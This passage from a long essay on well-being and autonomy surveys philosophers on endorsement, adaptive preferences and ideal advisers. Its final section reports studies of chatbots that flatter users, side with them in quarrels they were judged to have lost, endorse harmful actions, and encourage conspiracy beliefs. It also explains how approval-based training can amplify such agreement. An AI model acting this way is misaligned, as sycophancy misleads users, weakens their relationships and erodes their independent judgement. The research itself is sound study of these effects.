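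In *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, Badhwar defines well-being as happiness in a worthwhile life. She holds that such a life requires both autonomy, a disposition to think for oneself about important matters, and "reality-orientation", a disposition to seek the truth about those matters and live by it. Because these requirements are separate, Badhwar can say what is wrong with an endorsement without denying that it is the person's own. For example, a man might decide, against everyone's advice, that he is a great undiscovered tenor, and refuse to listen to recordings of himself. He thinks for himself but avoids the truth.

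However, a person with good dispositions can still be mistaken about a particular thing. The churchgoer who raised money for a fraudulent preacher may be a careful, truth-seeking man who met an unusually good liar. He would have both of Badhwar's traits and still endorse something on false grounds. Badhwar also expects people to understand the important aspects of their lives. That requirement would exclude the churchgoer, but for his ignorance of the facts rather than for any failure to seek them.

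People who reason well may also lack autonomy if they no longer trust their own reasoning. Benson describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a physician, treats her temperament as a medical condition. She trusts him and the science he cites, so she comes to believe she is incompetent. She can reason as well as before, but Benson thinks she lacks autonomy because she no longer regards herself as fit to answer for her own conduct. Ana would be in a similar position if a teacher's contempt left her unwilling to trust her own ear. Self-trust is an imperfect test, though, since a brash teenager may have far too much of it. It also doesn't always depend on other people's respect. Slaves who escaped had it even though everyone around them denied their standing.

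### Social conditions

Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy, which consider a person's relationships and social position. Most theorists accept that these affect whether someone learns to reflect and to trust their own judgement. Some go further and claim that acceptable social conditions are part of what autonomy is. On this view, two people with identical thoughts could differ in autonomy because one lives under someone else's power.

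Marina Oshana defends the stronger claim that people are autonomous only if they have actual power over the central matters of their lives. A feudal serf whose lord controls the general routine of his life lacks this power, even if he has reflected on his position and is content with it. Joseph Raz imagines a woman alone on a desert island with a wild animal that constantly hunts her. She may be perfectly rational, but she has no options beyond staying alive. We cannot identify what is wrong in either case by examining only the person's mind.

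Oshana's account has more trouble with people who resist oppression. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, notes that some philosophers see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana holds that her circumstances diminish her autonomy. Khader's main worry is practical. Respect for autonomy usually stops others from overriding people for their own good, so if oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, they lose that protection when they most need it.

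She draws on Uma Narayan's account of Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who veil in public and live mostly in seclusion. These women know that seclusion limits their education and movement, but they also value the standing it gives them, and some of their income comes from a shrine that depends on their reputation for purity. Outsiders who stopped the practice for the women's sake could leave them poorer. Narayan would count a normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person is seriously impaired or outright coerced.

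Westlund takes a position between Narayan's and Oshana's. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place, but only one is prepared to respond to other people's criticism. On Westlund's view, that woman is autonomous even if no critic ever persuades her. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* reports that Oshana and Westlund reached conflicting conclusions about the same example, a woman living under the Taliban.

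Some of this conflict eases if we consider one endorsement at a time. A serf who has no say over where he lives or works may still carve wood in the evenings because he thinks it worth doing, and he could stop whenever he liked. His endorsement of carving may well be autonomous even though his life as a whole is not. Whether Ana's endorsement of the piano is autonomous depends on whether she could give it up without losing something she needs, such as her parents' support.

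### Conditions that someone else could check

An observer can check, at least roughly, whether Ana had relevant information, an opportunity to reflect, acceptable alternatives and freedom from manipulation. These are easier to check than her second-order desires or her childhood, which the observer cannot inspect. Stability over time may be another sign of autonomy. Michael Bratman connects self-government with a person's longer-term plans, and a judgement that lasts is less likely to reflect a passing mood.

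| Condition | What an observer could check | Who would require it | Who would reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Does Ana know what serious practice involves? Has anyone misled her about her ability? | Badhwar, Robb | Frankfurt, Narayan |
| Opportunity to reflect | Has she had time to think it over, rested and in private? | Marilyn Friedman, Meyers | Buss |
| Absence of manipulation | Who has been trying to change her mind, and did they hide it? | Christman | Frankfurt |
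| Acceptable alternatives | What would she lose by stopping? | Oshana, Raz | Friedman, Narayan, Westlund |
| Stability over time | Does she say the same next month? | Bratman | Robb |

Some of these rejections are only partial. Friedman thinks coercive conditions make people's choices less reliable evidence of what they care about, but she allows that a woman could stay in an abusive marriage because of religious commitments that are her own. Narayan would still ask whether anyone was forcing Ana to play. Robb objects only to the idea that a new judgement has less authority because it is new, not to lasting endorsements.

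Stability deserves the least weight of the five. People can abandon a plan and still govern themselves. If Ana gives up the piano after learning that she has arthritis, her change of mind shows good judgement. An endorsement can also last for bad reasons. A family may get the same answer for twenty years because it keeps up its pressure, and an AI system that influences what its users later endorse could also keep their endorsements stable.

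Manipulation is the hardest thing to check for. Persuasion is not always manipulation. For example, a teacher who plays Ana a beautiful recording changes what she wants without manipulating her. Hidden methods and false claims are reasonable warning signs because they keep a person from assessing the influence. But an observer who finds neither can't rule out manipulation, especially in childhood.

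The observer may be biased too, and investigate only the endorsements they dislike. They might question whether Ana's upbringing explains her decision if she quits but not if she continues, even though it is at least as likely to explain why she continues. When an endorsement fails a check, we have less reason to rely on it, but we haven't learned what the person would endorse instead. If Ana was misinformed, for example, we have good reason to inform her and ask again.

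### How psychologists measure autonomous motivation

Psychologists mostly study autonomy by asking people why they do things. Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and caring relationships. *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being* (Martela and Sheldon, 2019) defines autonomy in this theory as a sense of volition and of owning one's behaviour. Autonomy in this sense is an experience, whereas for Oshana it is a person's position in the world.

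The theory arranges people's reasons on a scale from outside pressure to reasons they have made their own. Ana's reasons for practising could be:

- **External:** her parents will stop paying her rent if she quits.
- **Introjected:** she would feel guilty or ashamed if she didn't practise.
- **Identified:** she believes that playing well is worth the effort.
- **Integrated:** playing fits with her other values and with the kind of person she takes herself to be.

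Enjoyment is another kind of reason, called intrinsic in the theory. Endorsement in Robb's sense doesn't require enjoyment and is closest to identified and integrated reasons.

Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot used these distinctions to study what they called self-concordant goals, which fit a person's interests and values. Participants listed their personal goals and rated how far they pursued each one for external, introjected, identified and intrinsic reasons. The researchers added the identified and intrinsic ratings and subtracted the other two. On a scale from 1 to 9, if Ana gave 8 for identified, 6 for intrinsic, 3 for introjected and 1 for external, her score would be 10. If guilt raised her introjected rating to 8, her score would fall to 5, even though she valued playing the piano as much as before.

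In 1999, Sheldon and Elliot tested their model on three data sets that followed people over time. People with more self-concordant goals sustained their effort better, which made them more likely to achieve those goals. Achieving a goal also improved people's well-being more when the goal was self-concordant. Sheldon and Elliot attributed this to the experiences of autonomy, competence and relatedness that people accumulated while pursuing it. The model still fit the data when they accounted for other explanations, including how confident people were of succeeding.

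For Ana, this suggests that she will probably keep working at a goal she endorses. It is weaker evidence that endorsement causes the benefit, because the researchers measured people's reasons and did not assign them at random. A cheerful temperament might lead someone both to embrace their goals and to feel better later. The explanation also partly overlaps with what it explains, because people who say that their goals are their own will tend to report feeling autonomous while pursuing them.

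The choice of well-being measure also matters. Psychologists often use subjective well-being, which combines good moods, few bad moods and satisfaction with life. Many want to add a broader measure of living well, but Martela and Sheldon found at least 45 ways of measuring it, built from 63 elements. They cite a review in which the correlation between pleasant and broader well-being ranged from −0.3 to 0.8, depending on the measures. An objectivist can accept that self-concordant goals make people feel better and still ask whether those goals develop people's strengths.

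### What people's own reports cannot establish

A questionnaire about reasons can catch an introjected reason that Christman's original test misses. Benson's student feels bad about herself when she doesn't look right, which is close to the definition of an introjected reason. If she reported this honestly, her beauty routine would get a low score for autonomy. But if she had absorbed the standard more completely, she might feel no shame and say that looking good matters to her, and the same routine would count as autonomous.

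Hill's deferential wife would probably score highly too, as would a contented serf or a thoroughly hypnotized person. They could all be answering honestly, because people can accurately describe how their reasons feel without knowing where those reasons came from, what they have not been told, or what would happen if they stopped acting on them. Researchers can measure only stability from the ratings alone, by collecting them more than once.

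The reports become more informative when someone else supplies the missing facts. Suppose Ana gives the piano high ratings, then learns that the teacher who praised her talent praises every pupil who might buy more lessons. An independent teacher assesses her frankly, and her parents assure her that they will support her whether or not she plays. If she still rates her reasons the same way, those ratings are much better evidence that the endorsement is hers, though they may still not reflect an influence that nobody has thought to tell her about.

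## When endorsed choice and objective good come apart

Even if Ana's endorsement of the piano passes every check, it can still conflict with how she spends her evenings, or with what an objectivist thinks is good for her. We can find such conflicts by asking whether a person chooses an activity, whether they endorse it, and whether it is objectively good for them. The examples below assume a perfectionist view of objective good, which other theorists would dispute.

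| Chosen? | Endorsed? | Objectively good? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ana's three evenings at the piano |
| Yes | Yes | No | Rawls's mathematician counting blades of grass |
| Yes | No | Yes | Practice that Ana does only so that her parents keep paying her rent |
| Yes | No | No | The evenings on the feed that Ana regrets |
| No | Yes | Yes | The extra piano evenings she wishes she had had |
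| No | Yes | No | The audition that a self-deceived tenor keeps putting off |
| No | No | Yes | The piano, if Ana gives it up after careful thought |
| No | No | No | Balancing spoons, which Ana could do well but never does |

A labourer who has stopped hoping for fair pay and a wife who always defers to her husband can belong in the same row as the mathematician. They too may choose and endorse lives that an objectivist thinks are bad for them. We can doubt that their endorsements are autonomous, while the mathematician's seems to be her own. A learner would reach different conclusions about these people depending on the evidence it used.

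| Case | From choices | From statements | From autonomous endorsement | From an objective measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's regretted evenings on the feed | She prefers the feed | It depends when someone asks her | Less of the feed | Less of the feed |
| Ana's missed piano evenings | She prefers other things | She wants to play more | More piano | More piano |
| A labourer used to low pay | She accepts the pay | She accepts the pay | Unclear, because she has had no alternatives | She is deprived |
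| Hill's deferential wife | Deferring suits her | Deferring suits her | Unclear, because philosophers disagree about her autonomy | Her own capacities are going to waste |
| The grass counter | She prefers counting | She wants to count | Counting | Something else |
| Ana after giving up the piano | She prefers other things | She doesn't want to play | No piano | Piano |

### Regretted evenings and missed ones

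A learner that relies on choices will offer Ana more of the feed. Perfectionists and hybrid theorists call this a mistake, and so do desire theorists who count only what she would want after thinking it over. For someone who thinks people benefit from getting what they actually want, whether the feed is good for her depends on what counts as wanting.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only attraction matters to well-being. He discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees. The man wants to turn radios on only in the sense that he tends to do it. Ana's viewing log would look the same whether she was only disposed to watch the clips or was attracted to them. If her thumb brings up the next clip before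 she has any feeling about it, she is like the man with the radios. If each clip really appeals to her, the evening was good for her to that extent, whatever she thinks on Sunday.

The distinction also complicates the evidence from endorsement. Heathwood describes a smoker who resolves to quit and spends a month resisting almost constant cravings. At every moment he does what he most wants on balance, which is not to smoke, but the month is miserable. If he then died of an unrelated cause, quitting would have done him no good. On Heathwood's view, the smoker's desire to quit was not an attraction, so acting on it brought no direct benefit. Ana's Sunday wish for more piano could be a resolution of this kind. Heathwood would then say that an extra evening of scales benefits her only if it leads to playing she is drawn to, whereas Robb would count the evening itself as a benefit because Ana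 endorses it.

Ana might remove most of the conflict between what she chooses and what she endorses by changing the conditions in which she chooses. If she puts her phone in another room, plays more and is glad she did, all four kinds of evidence will favour the piano.

### Adaptive preferences

People can also come to endorse a life because they have adjusted to having little choice. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) defines adaptive preference formation as the unconscious altering of our preferences in light of the options we have. This process works only while the person is unaware of it, since a fox who realised he disliked the grapes only because they were out of reach would probably stop thinking them sour. Colburn argues that adaptive preferences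 are not autonomous because the person has not decided on them.

People can also deliberately adjust their preferences to their circumstances. Elster called this character planning, and it may even increase a person's autonomy. Yelle (2014), in *Alienation, Deprivation, and the Well-being of Persons*, discusses an essay by Jorge Luis Borges, who went blind but did not regard it as a total misfortune. Borges described other writers whose blindness had improved their memory or helped them concentrate. A learner that used eyesight as an objective measure of well-being would count the loss of sight but miss these benefits.

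Deprivation can distort what people say about themselves as well as what they choose. Amartya Sen cites a survey by a public health institute near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only about one in forty widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. A learner that relied on these statements would prioritize the widowers for medical care.

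Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. Jayamma earned less than the men and had no prospect of promotion, but she did not protest because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum concludes that we need an independent list of basic human capabilities to judge such lives, since people's expectations may reflect what they have had to put up with. By that standard, a learner would be wrong to infer from Jayamma's years at the kiln that her pay was good enough. A desire theorist can agree, because better pay would let her satisfy more of her desires, including some she has not yet allowed herself to form.

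Khader thinks people in Jayamma's position may still be autonomous. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference adaptive when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. Someone with such a preference may be reasoning well. If the kiln is the only employer for miles and Jayamma would be fired for complaining, keeping quiet is sensible. A learner could correctly infer that she prefers this job to none, but would have no evidence of how she would compare it with a job that paid fairly. Khader's definition suggests improving her options to see whether her preference changes.

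### The deferential wife

Hill's deferential wife, who counts her own interests as less important than her husband's, need not be poor. Her choices and her statements agree, so a learner using either would conclude that this life suits her. It would also learn to follow her husband's tastes when choosing for her.

In a 1973 essay on servility, Thomas Hill argued that the deferential wife fails to appreciate her own moral rights, which is different from being misinformed about her alternatives. A perfectionist would add that she is neglecting her own capacities, and would reject the learner's conclusion that her life suits her. A hedonist would accept that conclusion, provided she is as contented as she seems.

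For a desire theorist, it matters whether the wife is attracted to serving her husband or only thinks it right. Heathwood imagines two friends who both badly want the last slice of pizza. One claims to be full so that the other can have it. His craving lasts all evening, but he wouldn't change his decision. He did what he most wanted, yet he made a real sacrifice, because the pizza was what attracted him. When the wife forms an interest of her own and puts it aside, she may be making the same kind of sacrifice. But if she has stopped forming such interests, the desire theorist has nothing to weigh against her contentment.

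She might later inherit some money and make friends outside the marriage, and her husband might start asking what she would like. If she soon stops deferring to him, her earlier endorsement probably depended on her circumstances. If she still defers to him years later, Frankfurt's and Westlund's tests may give different answers about whether she is autonomous. Someone might accept that she is autonomous and still think she is missing out. That would be a claim about value, which no further change in her circumstances could settle.

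### The grass counter and Ana's refusal

Rawls's mathematician wants to count blades of grass, and nobody has deceived or deprived her. Rawls thinks we would first look for some other explanation of her wish, such as a neurosis that gave her an early aversion to company. If there is none, he accepts that counting grass is good for her.

If a woman with a gift for mathematics loves to spend her days counting, a learner would conclude from her choices, her statements or her autonomous endorsement that counting is good for her. Only an objective measure would give a different result. A perfectionist thinks she is wasting her gift. A strict hybrid theory implies that a day of counting does her no good, even if she loves all of it. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to prefer a permissive hybrid theory. Hedonists and most desire theorists think that only the objectivist is mistaken here.

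The case is reversed if Ana thinks carefully about the piano and gives it up. Her choices, statements and endorsement then all count against playing, and only her aptitude counts in favour. A pure perfectionist would say that a system should keep encouraging her to play, while desire theorists and strict hybrid theorists would say that it should stop.

Some philosophers accept Connie Rosati's requirement, quoted in Raibley's *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (2010), that something can be good for a person only if she is "capable of caring about it". This doesn't rule out playing the piano as good for Ana, because she cared about it for years and could do so again. To rule it out, a theorist needs the stronger claim that she must actually endorse playing. Sarch (2010) argues that we should not believe even the weaker requirement, since none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds.

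Yelle thinks a theory of well-being has to balance the intuition that a person's good should not be alien to them with the intuition that people can be deprived of something good. The worry about deprivation is strongest in the grass counter's case, and the worry about alienation is strongest in Ana's. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* explains that hybrid theories attract philosophers because they seem to avoid both defective desires and alienating goods, but that Ana's neglected talent cannot count as a loss under a strict hybrid theory.

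The objective measure can also be wrong about less unusual lives. In an example of Haybron's that Yelle discusses, Angela has already given her country a great deal and could retire in comfort, but she takes another job. Retiring would have let her do more of what she values, but it would not have made her or her activities any more excellent. If retirement would still have been better for her, measuring excellence does not measure well-being.

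### Ideal advisers

Many philosophers hope to correct people's mistakes without relying on a list of objective goods, by looking to what a person would want with better information and reasoning. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People also fail to want things they would enjoy, such as a fruit they have never tasted. John Harsanyi's version of this approach, quoted in a LessWrong essay co-written by crazy88, counts the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

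However, an informed person may need different things from an uninformed one. A fully informed Ana would not want to ask a teacher about her talent, because she would already know the answer, but the real Ana has good reason to ask. Railton avoids this problem by considering what the informed Ana would want the real Ana to want. Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

David Enoch objects that subjectivists, who hold that a person's desires are what make things good for them, have no good reason to idealise those desires. We have reason to check a watch's battery only because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Sobel replies with the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might make sure that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't affect the first flavour. They have no correct answer in mind, and only want the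 person to respond to what the ice cream is really like. This is a convincing reason to inform people before consulting their desires. But it gives no reason to override desires that survive the information, such as those of the grass counter, who already knows what counting grass is like.

Fifteen years earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel had himself called the most ambitious form of idealisation, the full-information approach, unworkable. He argued that we can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave us unable to experience another without bias. If Ana had spent thirty years on the concert stage, those years would affect how she experienced thirty years as a gardener.

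The adviser could try to solve this by living each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts she could then judge the lives well. Suddenly remembering a life alongside many others is very different from living it, and the process might drive her insane. She might also see the real Ana's limited life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that Ana would be better off dead.

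It is also unclear which adviser to consult. An informed Ana at twenty and an informed Ana at sixty might give conflicting advice, and choosing either would be arbitrary. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, raises the same difficulty for Rawls's theory, since people's tastes change with age for reasons unrelated to information.

One of Rosati's own two objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review, is that the adviser may care about things that the person doesn't. For example, an adviser needs empathy to understand how the person's blunt criticism hurts his friends. If the person has no empathy himself, he may be unmoved by what an empathetic adviser wants for him.

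Rosati also doubts that one adviser could appreciate every kind of life. Someone who chooses licorice ice cream over peach keeps the same tastes, but someone deciding whether to be attentive or obtuse towards other people is deciding which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own to give her a preference between them.

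Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an adviser to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only if the adviser knows everything about the options. A theory could instead require the adviser to know only what the person is capable of knowing. According to *Against utilitarianism*, which reconstructs Sobel's argument, some published replies also drop the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake. Stephen Campbell, for example, would have the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

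That is a good reply if the adviser's preferences are evidence of what is good for Ana, just as a doctor's second opinion is useful even though doctors make mistakes. It works less well if the adviser's preferences make things good for Ana, because then there is no independent fact for the ranking to approximate. The essay by crazy88 makes a similar distinction in defending coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

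### How far to idealise

If we change the person only slightly, some apparent errors will remain. Telling the deferential wife what jobs she could get may not change her belief that her interests matter less than her husband's. If we change her more, say by giving her a firm sense of her own worth, we will probably get the answer we expected, but we will have supplied the value that her endorsement was supposed to reveal. She may also have become a different kind of person, and Raibley notes that the preferences of a very different counterpart don't seem a reliable guide to the actual person's good. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related worry that the limitations we idealise away help shape our capacity to value things.

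Loeb (1995) finds a version of this dilemma in the leading theories. He argues that Richard Brandt's idealisation does not adequately capture the idea that information improves a person's desires. He thinks Railton's captures it better, but only by undermining Railton's own requirement that a person's good must connect with what they care about. Loeb recommends abandoning the whole approach.

A less drastic response is to restrict the adviser. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what an informed self could reasonably want for the actual self depends on what it could reliably convey. An adviser could tell Ana that she learns unusually fast, but might be unable to convey what forty years of performing are like. This keeps the adviser's recommendations to ones Ana could understand, but leaves out some of what she would need to compare the two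 lives fully.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for a person depends on how they feel about it while leading it. It rejects the idea that their preference between two lives determines which is better for them. On this view, the value of a musical life to Ana depends on how she would feel about it while living it. If she had become a gardener instead, her opinion of the musical life would be irrelevant.

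Even an accurate description of Ana's ideal life could mislead a system that tried to bring her closer to it, because, as Raibley points out, the second-best life for someone may look quite unlike the best one. If Ana's best life is as a concert pianist in Vienna but no conservatoire will take her, moving to Vienna would still make her life more like the ideal. But it might leave her lonely and short of money, when she could have been happy teaching children at home.

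### The subjectivist reply

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that we don't need to idealise people's desires. On his theory, satisfying a desire is good for a person and frustrating it is bad, in proportion to the desire's strength, and the value of a life is the total. He counts only desires for things people want for their own sake and still want when they get them.

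Many desires that seem defective are harmful only in their consequences. Suppose someone skips the dentist to avoid the drill, which satisfies a desire of strength 5. The resulting toothache then frustrates desires with a combined strength of 2 on each of the next ten days. The total is 5 − 20 = −15, compared with −5 for keeping the appointment, so the theory already implies that skipping the dentist was a mistake, with no need for an ideal adviser.

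Heathwood treats desires that come from advertising similarly. A person who orders a gadget after seeing a late-night television ad will often stop wanting it once it arrives, so getting it does them no good. But if they remain pleased with it, he thinks it benefits them, because an objectionable origin is not enough to make a desire defective. By the same reasoning, the deferential wife benefits when she gets what she wants, even if she wants it because of an unfair upbringing. Heathwood could still say that another life would have satisfied more of her desires, but not that her deference was bad for her in itself.

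Raibley objects that the strength of a desire is a poor measure of its importance. A diner may feel an intense desire for ketchup and much fainter desires for her long-term goals. He would instead count what people value, meaning what they identify with and care about over time.

*How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* defends a similar theory and explains how someone's values can be mistaken by the standard of their other values. A person with anorexia who values thinness above everything cannot pursue it without sacrificing their health and perhaps their life. The theory recommends looking for changes that would let people fulfil more of their values, and it allows that several different lives could be about equally good for the same person.

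Ana's regretted evenings are a mistake on this view if they keep her from music she values. But the grass counter makes no mistake unless counting leaves her other values unfulfilled, and Ana makes no mistake if she gives up the piano because she no longer values it. In these last two cases, Raibley and Heathwood can agree that the objectivist has not identified an error.

An objectivist can answer by considering children, whose desires are still forming. Parents try to raise children to want the right things, and if well-being is only desire satisfaction, it is unclear what makes some desires the right ones. If parents could raise their daughter to love mathematics and her friends or to love counting blades of grass, and knew she would be equally satisfied either way, most would choose mathematics and friends and would think they were doing it for her sake. A subjectivist can reply that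 in real life mathematics and friends would satisfy her more fully and for longer, and that our intuitions may not adjust when we stipulate equal satisfaction. The parents may also want her life to be admirable, in addition to being good for her. Learning more about the daughter would not settle this disagreement.

The choice of theory matters especially when a system can influence what people want. Raibley notes that people can increase their desire satisfaction by cultivating desires for things that are easy to get. A system that aimed to satisfy Ana's desires could do the same by making her fonder of the feed. If she ended up with more satisfaction overall, Heathwood's theory would count this as an improvement. Raibley thinks it is harder to manipulate what people really care about, so a system that aimed to fulfil Ana's values would have less opportunity to do this. But years of pressure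 may have shaped the deferential wife's values too.

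## Evidence that approval, later endorsement and benefit diverge when people use AI

Researchers have begun to measure these conflicts in people who use chatbots and news feeds, mostly by comparing two kinds of evidence, such as which conversations users rated highly and which they regretted.

### Approval and regret

In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. It defines values as guiding principles that hold across many situations, and argues that each person has to discover their own. This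 standard is therefore close to autonomous endorsement, and it includes no list of objective goods.

A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so the researchers mostly looked for potential disempowerment. Suppose Ana has quarrelled with her former piano teacher. If Claude tells her that the teacher is clearly a narcissist, the conversation could distort her beliefs. If she asks whether she was in the wrong and simply accepts Claude's verdict, Claude's values could replace hers. If she sends the teacher a letter that Claude wrote in its entirety, her action may not express what she values.

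A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose test, since rating a severe case as moderate would still count as agreement.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The other two severe forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were much more common. When these are included, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the three forms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use.

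Evidence of actual harm was scarcer. The researchers looked for signs of it within the same conversation, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting following Claude's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent) and of distorted actions in about 270 (0.018 per cent), but no cases of distorted value judgements. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached, and then came back upset. The researchers' summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

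Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. But at such low rates, small classification errors matter. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, it would produce 150 false cases, more than half of the 270. Regret is also an imperfect sign that an action conflicted with someone's values. A man may regret a message because his former girlfriend blocked him, even though it expressed exactly what he meant.

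Regret is also absent in some of the worst cases. Most users who had adopted conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement still believed them, although some had lost money or damaged their relationships. A system that relied on users to complain would miss these cases.

The researchers measured approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, for all three forms of disempowerment. The share was also above average where there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements. This last result is less informative than it looks, because those signs often include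 expressions of regret, and users who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

The study compares approval with regret mostly indirectly. It shows that users approve of conversations that carry a risk of regret, but it doesn't follow anyone from approval to regret. Relationship advice might also attract more thumbs-up than help with code, regardless of quality, though Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across topics. They could not check how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

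Sharma and colleagues also allow that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't consider deference disempowering in itself, since adults sometimes knowingly hand authority to someone else. If Ana lets an assistant choose her practice pieces, understands how it chooses them, and would make the same arrangement again after thinking it over, her thumbs-up matches her endorsement. It probably doesn't if she defers only because she has stopped trusting her own musical judgment. The two cases would look much alike in a single transcript, and the researchers examined each conversation in isolation.

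### Sycophancy

Training on approval can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a chatbot's strong tendency to agree. Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with users half the time in some conversations, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 55 per cent of comparisons. By the same calculation as for Ana's evening suggestions, the best policy is to agree 88 per cent of the time if the penalty weight *λ* is 0.1, and 98 per cent of the time if it is 0.05. Researchers call such excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy.

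Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers favoured disempowering ones. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations in which a user invited a disempowering answer, for example by asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. For each, they sampled 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had another model label the disempowering ones. They then had the reward model choose the best answer from increasingly large sets. If it had favoured disempowering answers, their share of the chosen answers would have risen as the sets grew.

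The reward model barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so it did not reproduce the preference for them in the thumbs-up data. Its training in honesty and harmlessness may have offset the raters' liking for agreement, but the test could not establish this. The artificial conversations were also unlike ordinary use, and the labels were noisy. The labelling model sometimes gave identical advice different labels because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

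Finished chatbots often agree with people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. Another test used 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of the actions on which they took a clear position.

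They then ran three experiments to see how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated differences, in points on seven-point scales, between people who got the supportive version and people who got the critical one.

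| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

In both the tone experiment and the live one, people who got the supportive version trusted the source more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

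Because nobody received a neutral answer, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from flattery strengthening people's belief that they were right and how much from criticism weakening it. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because participants often read neutral answers as agreement. In the live experiment, some people may also have been in the right, so a supportive chatbot could have been telling them the truth.

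These experiments measure a gap between approval and how people treat others. The researchers did not later ask participants whether they regretted not apologising, and willingness to apologise is not a measure of well-being. Theorists who count friendship as an objective good would see lost friendships as a loss of well-being, but the researchers measured intentions after one exchange and did not follow the friendships.

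The results bear more directly on whether an endorsement is autonomous. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not make it less persuasive. They probably needed to know that the chatbot tends to side with whoever is talking to it, just as Ana needed to know that the teacher praised every pupil likely to buy more lessons.

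Cheng and colleagues argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made chatbots more sycophantic. The ratings in their study show that such training would reward sycophancy. To show that it has made chatbots more sycophantic, researchers would have to compare models before and after this training, because sycophancy could also come from the text a model first learned from or its developer's instructions.

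### Liking and wanting over a month

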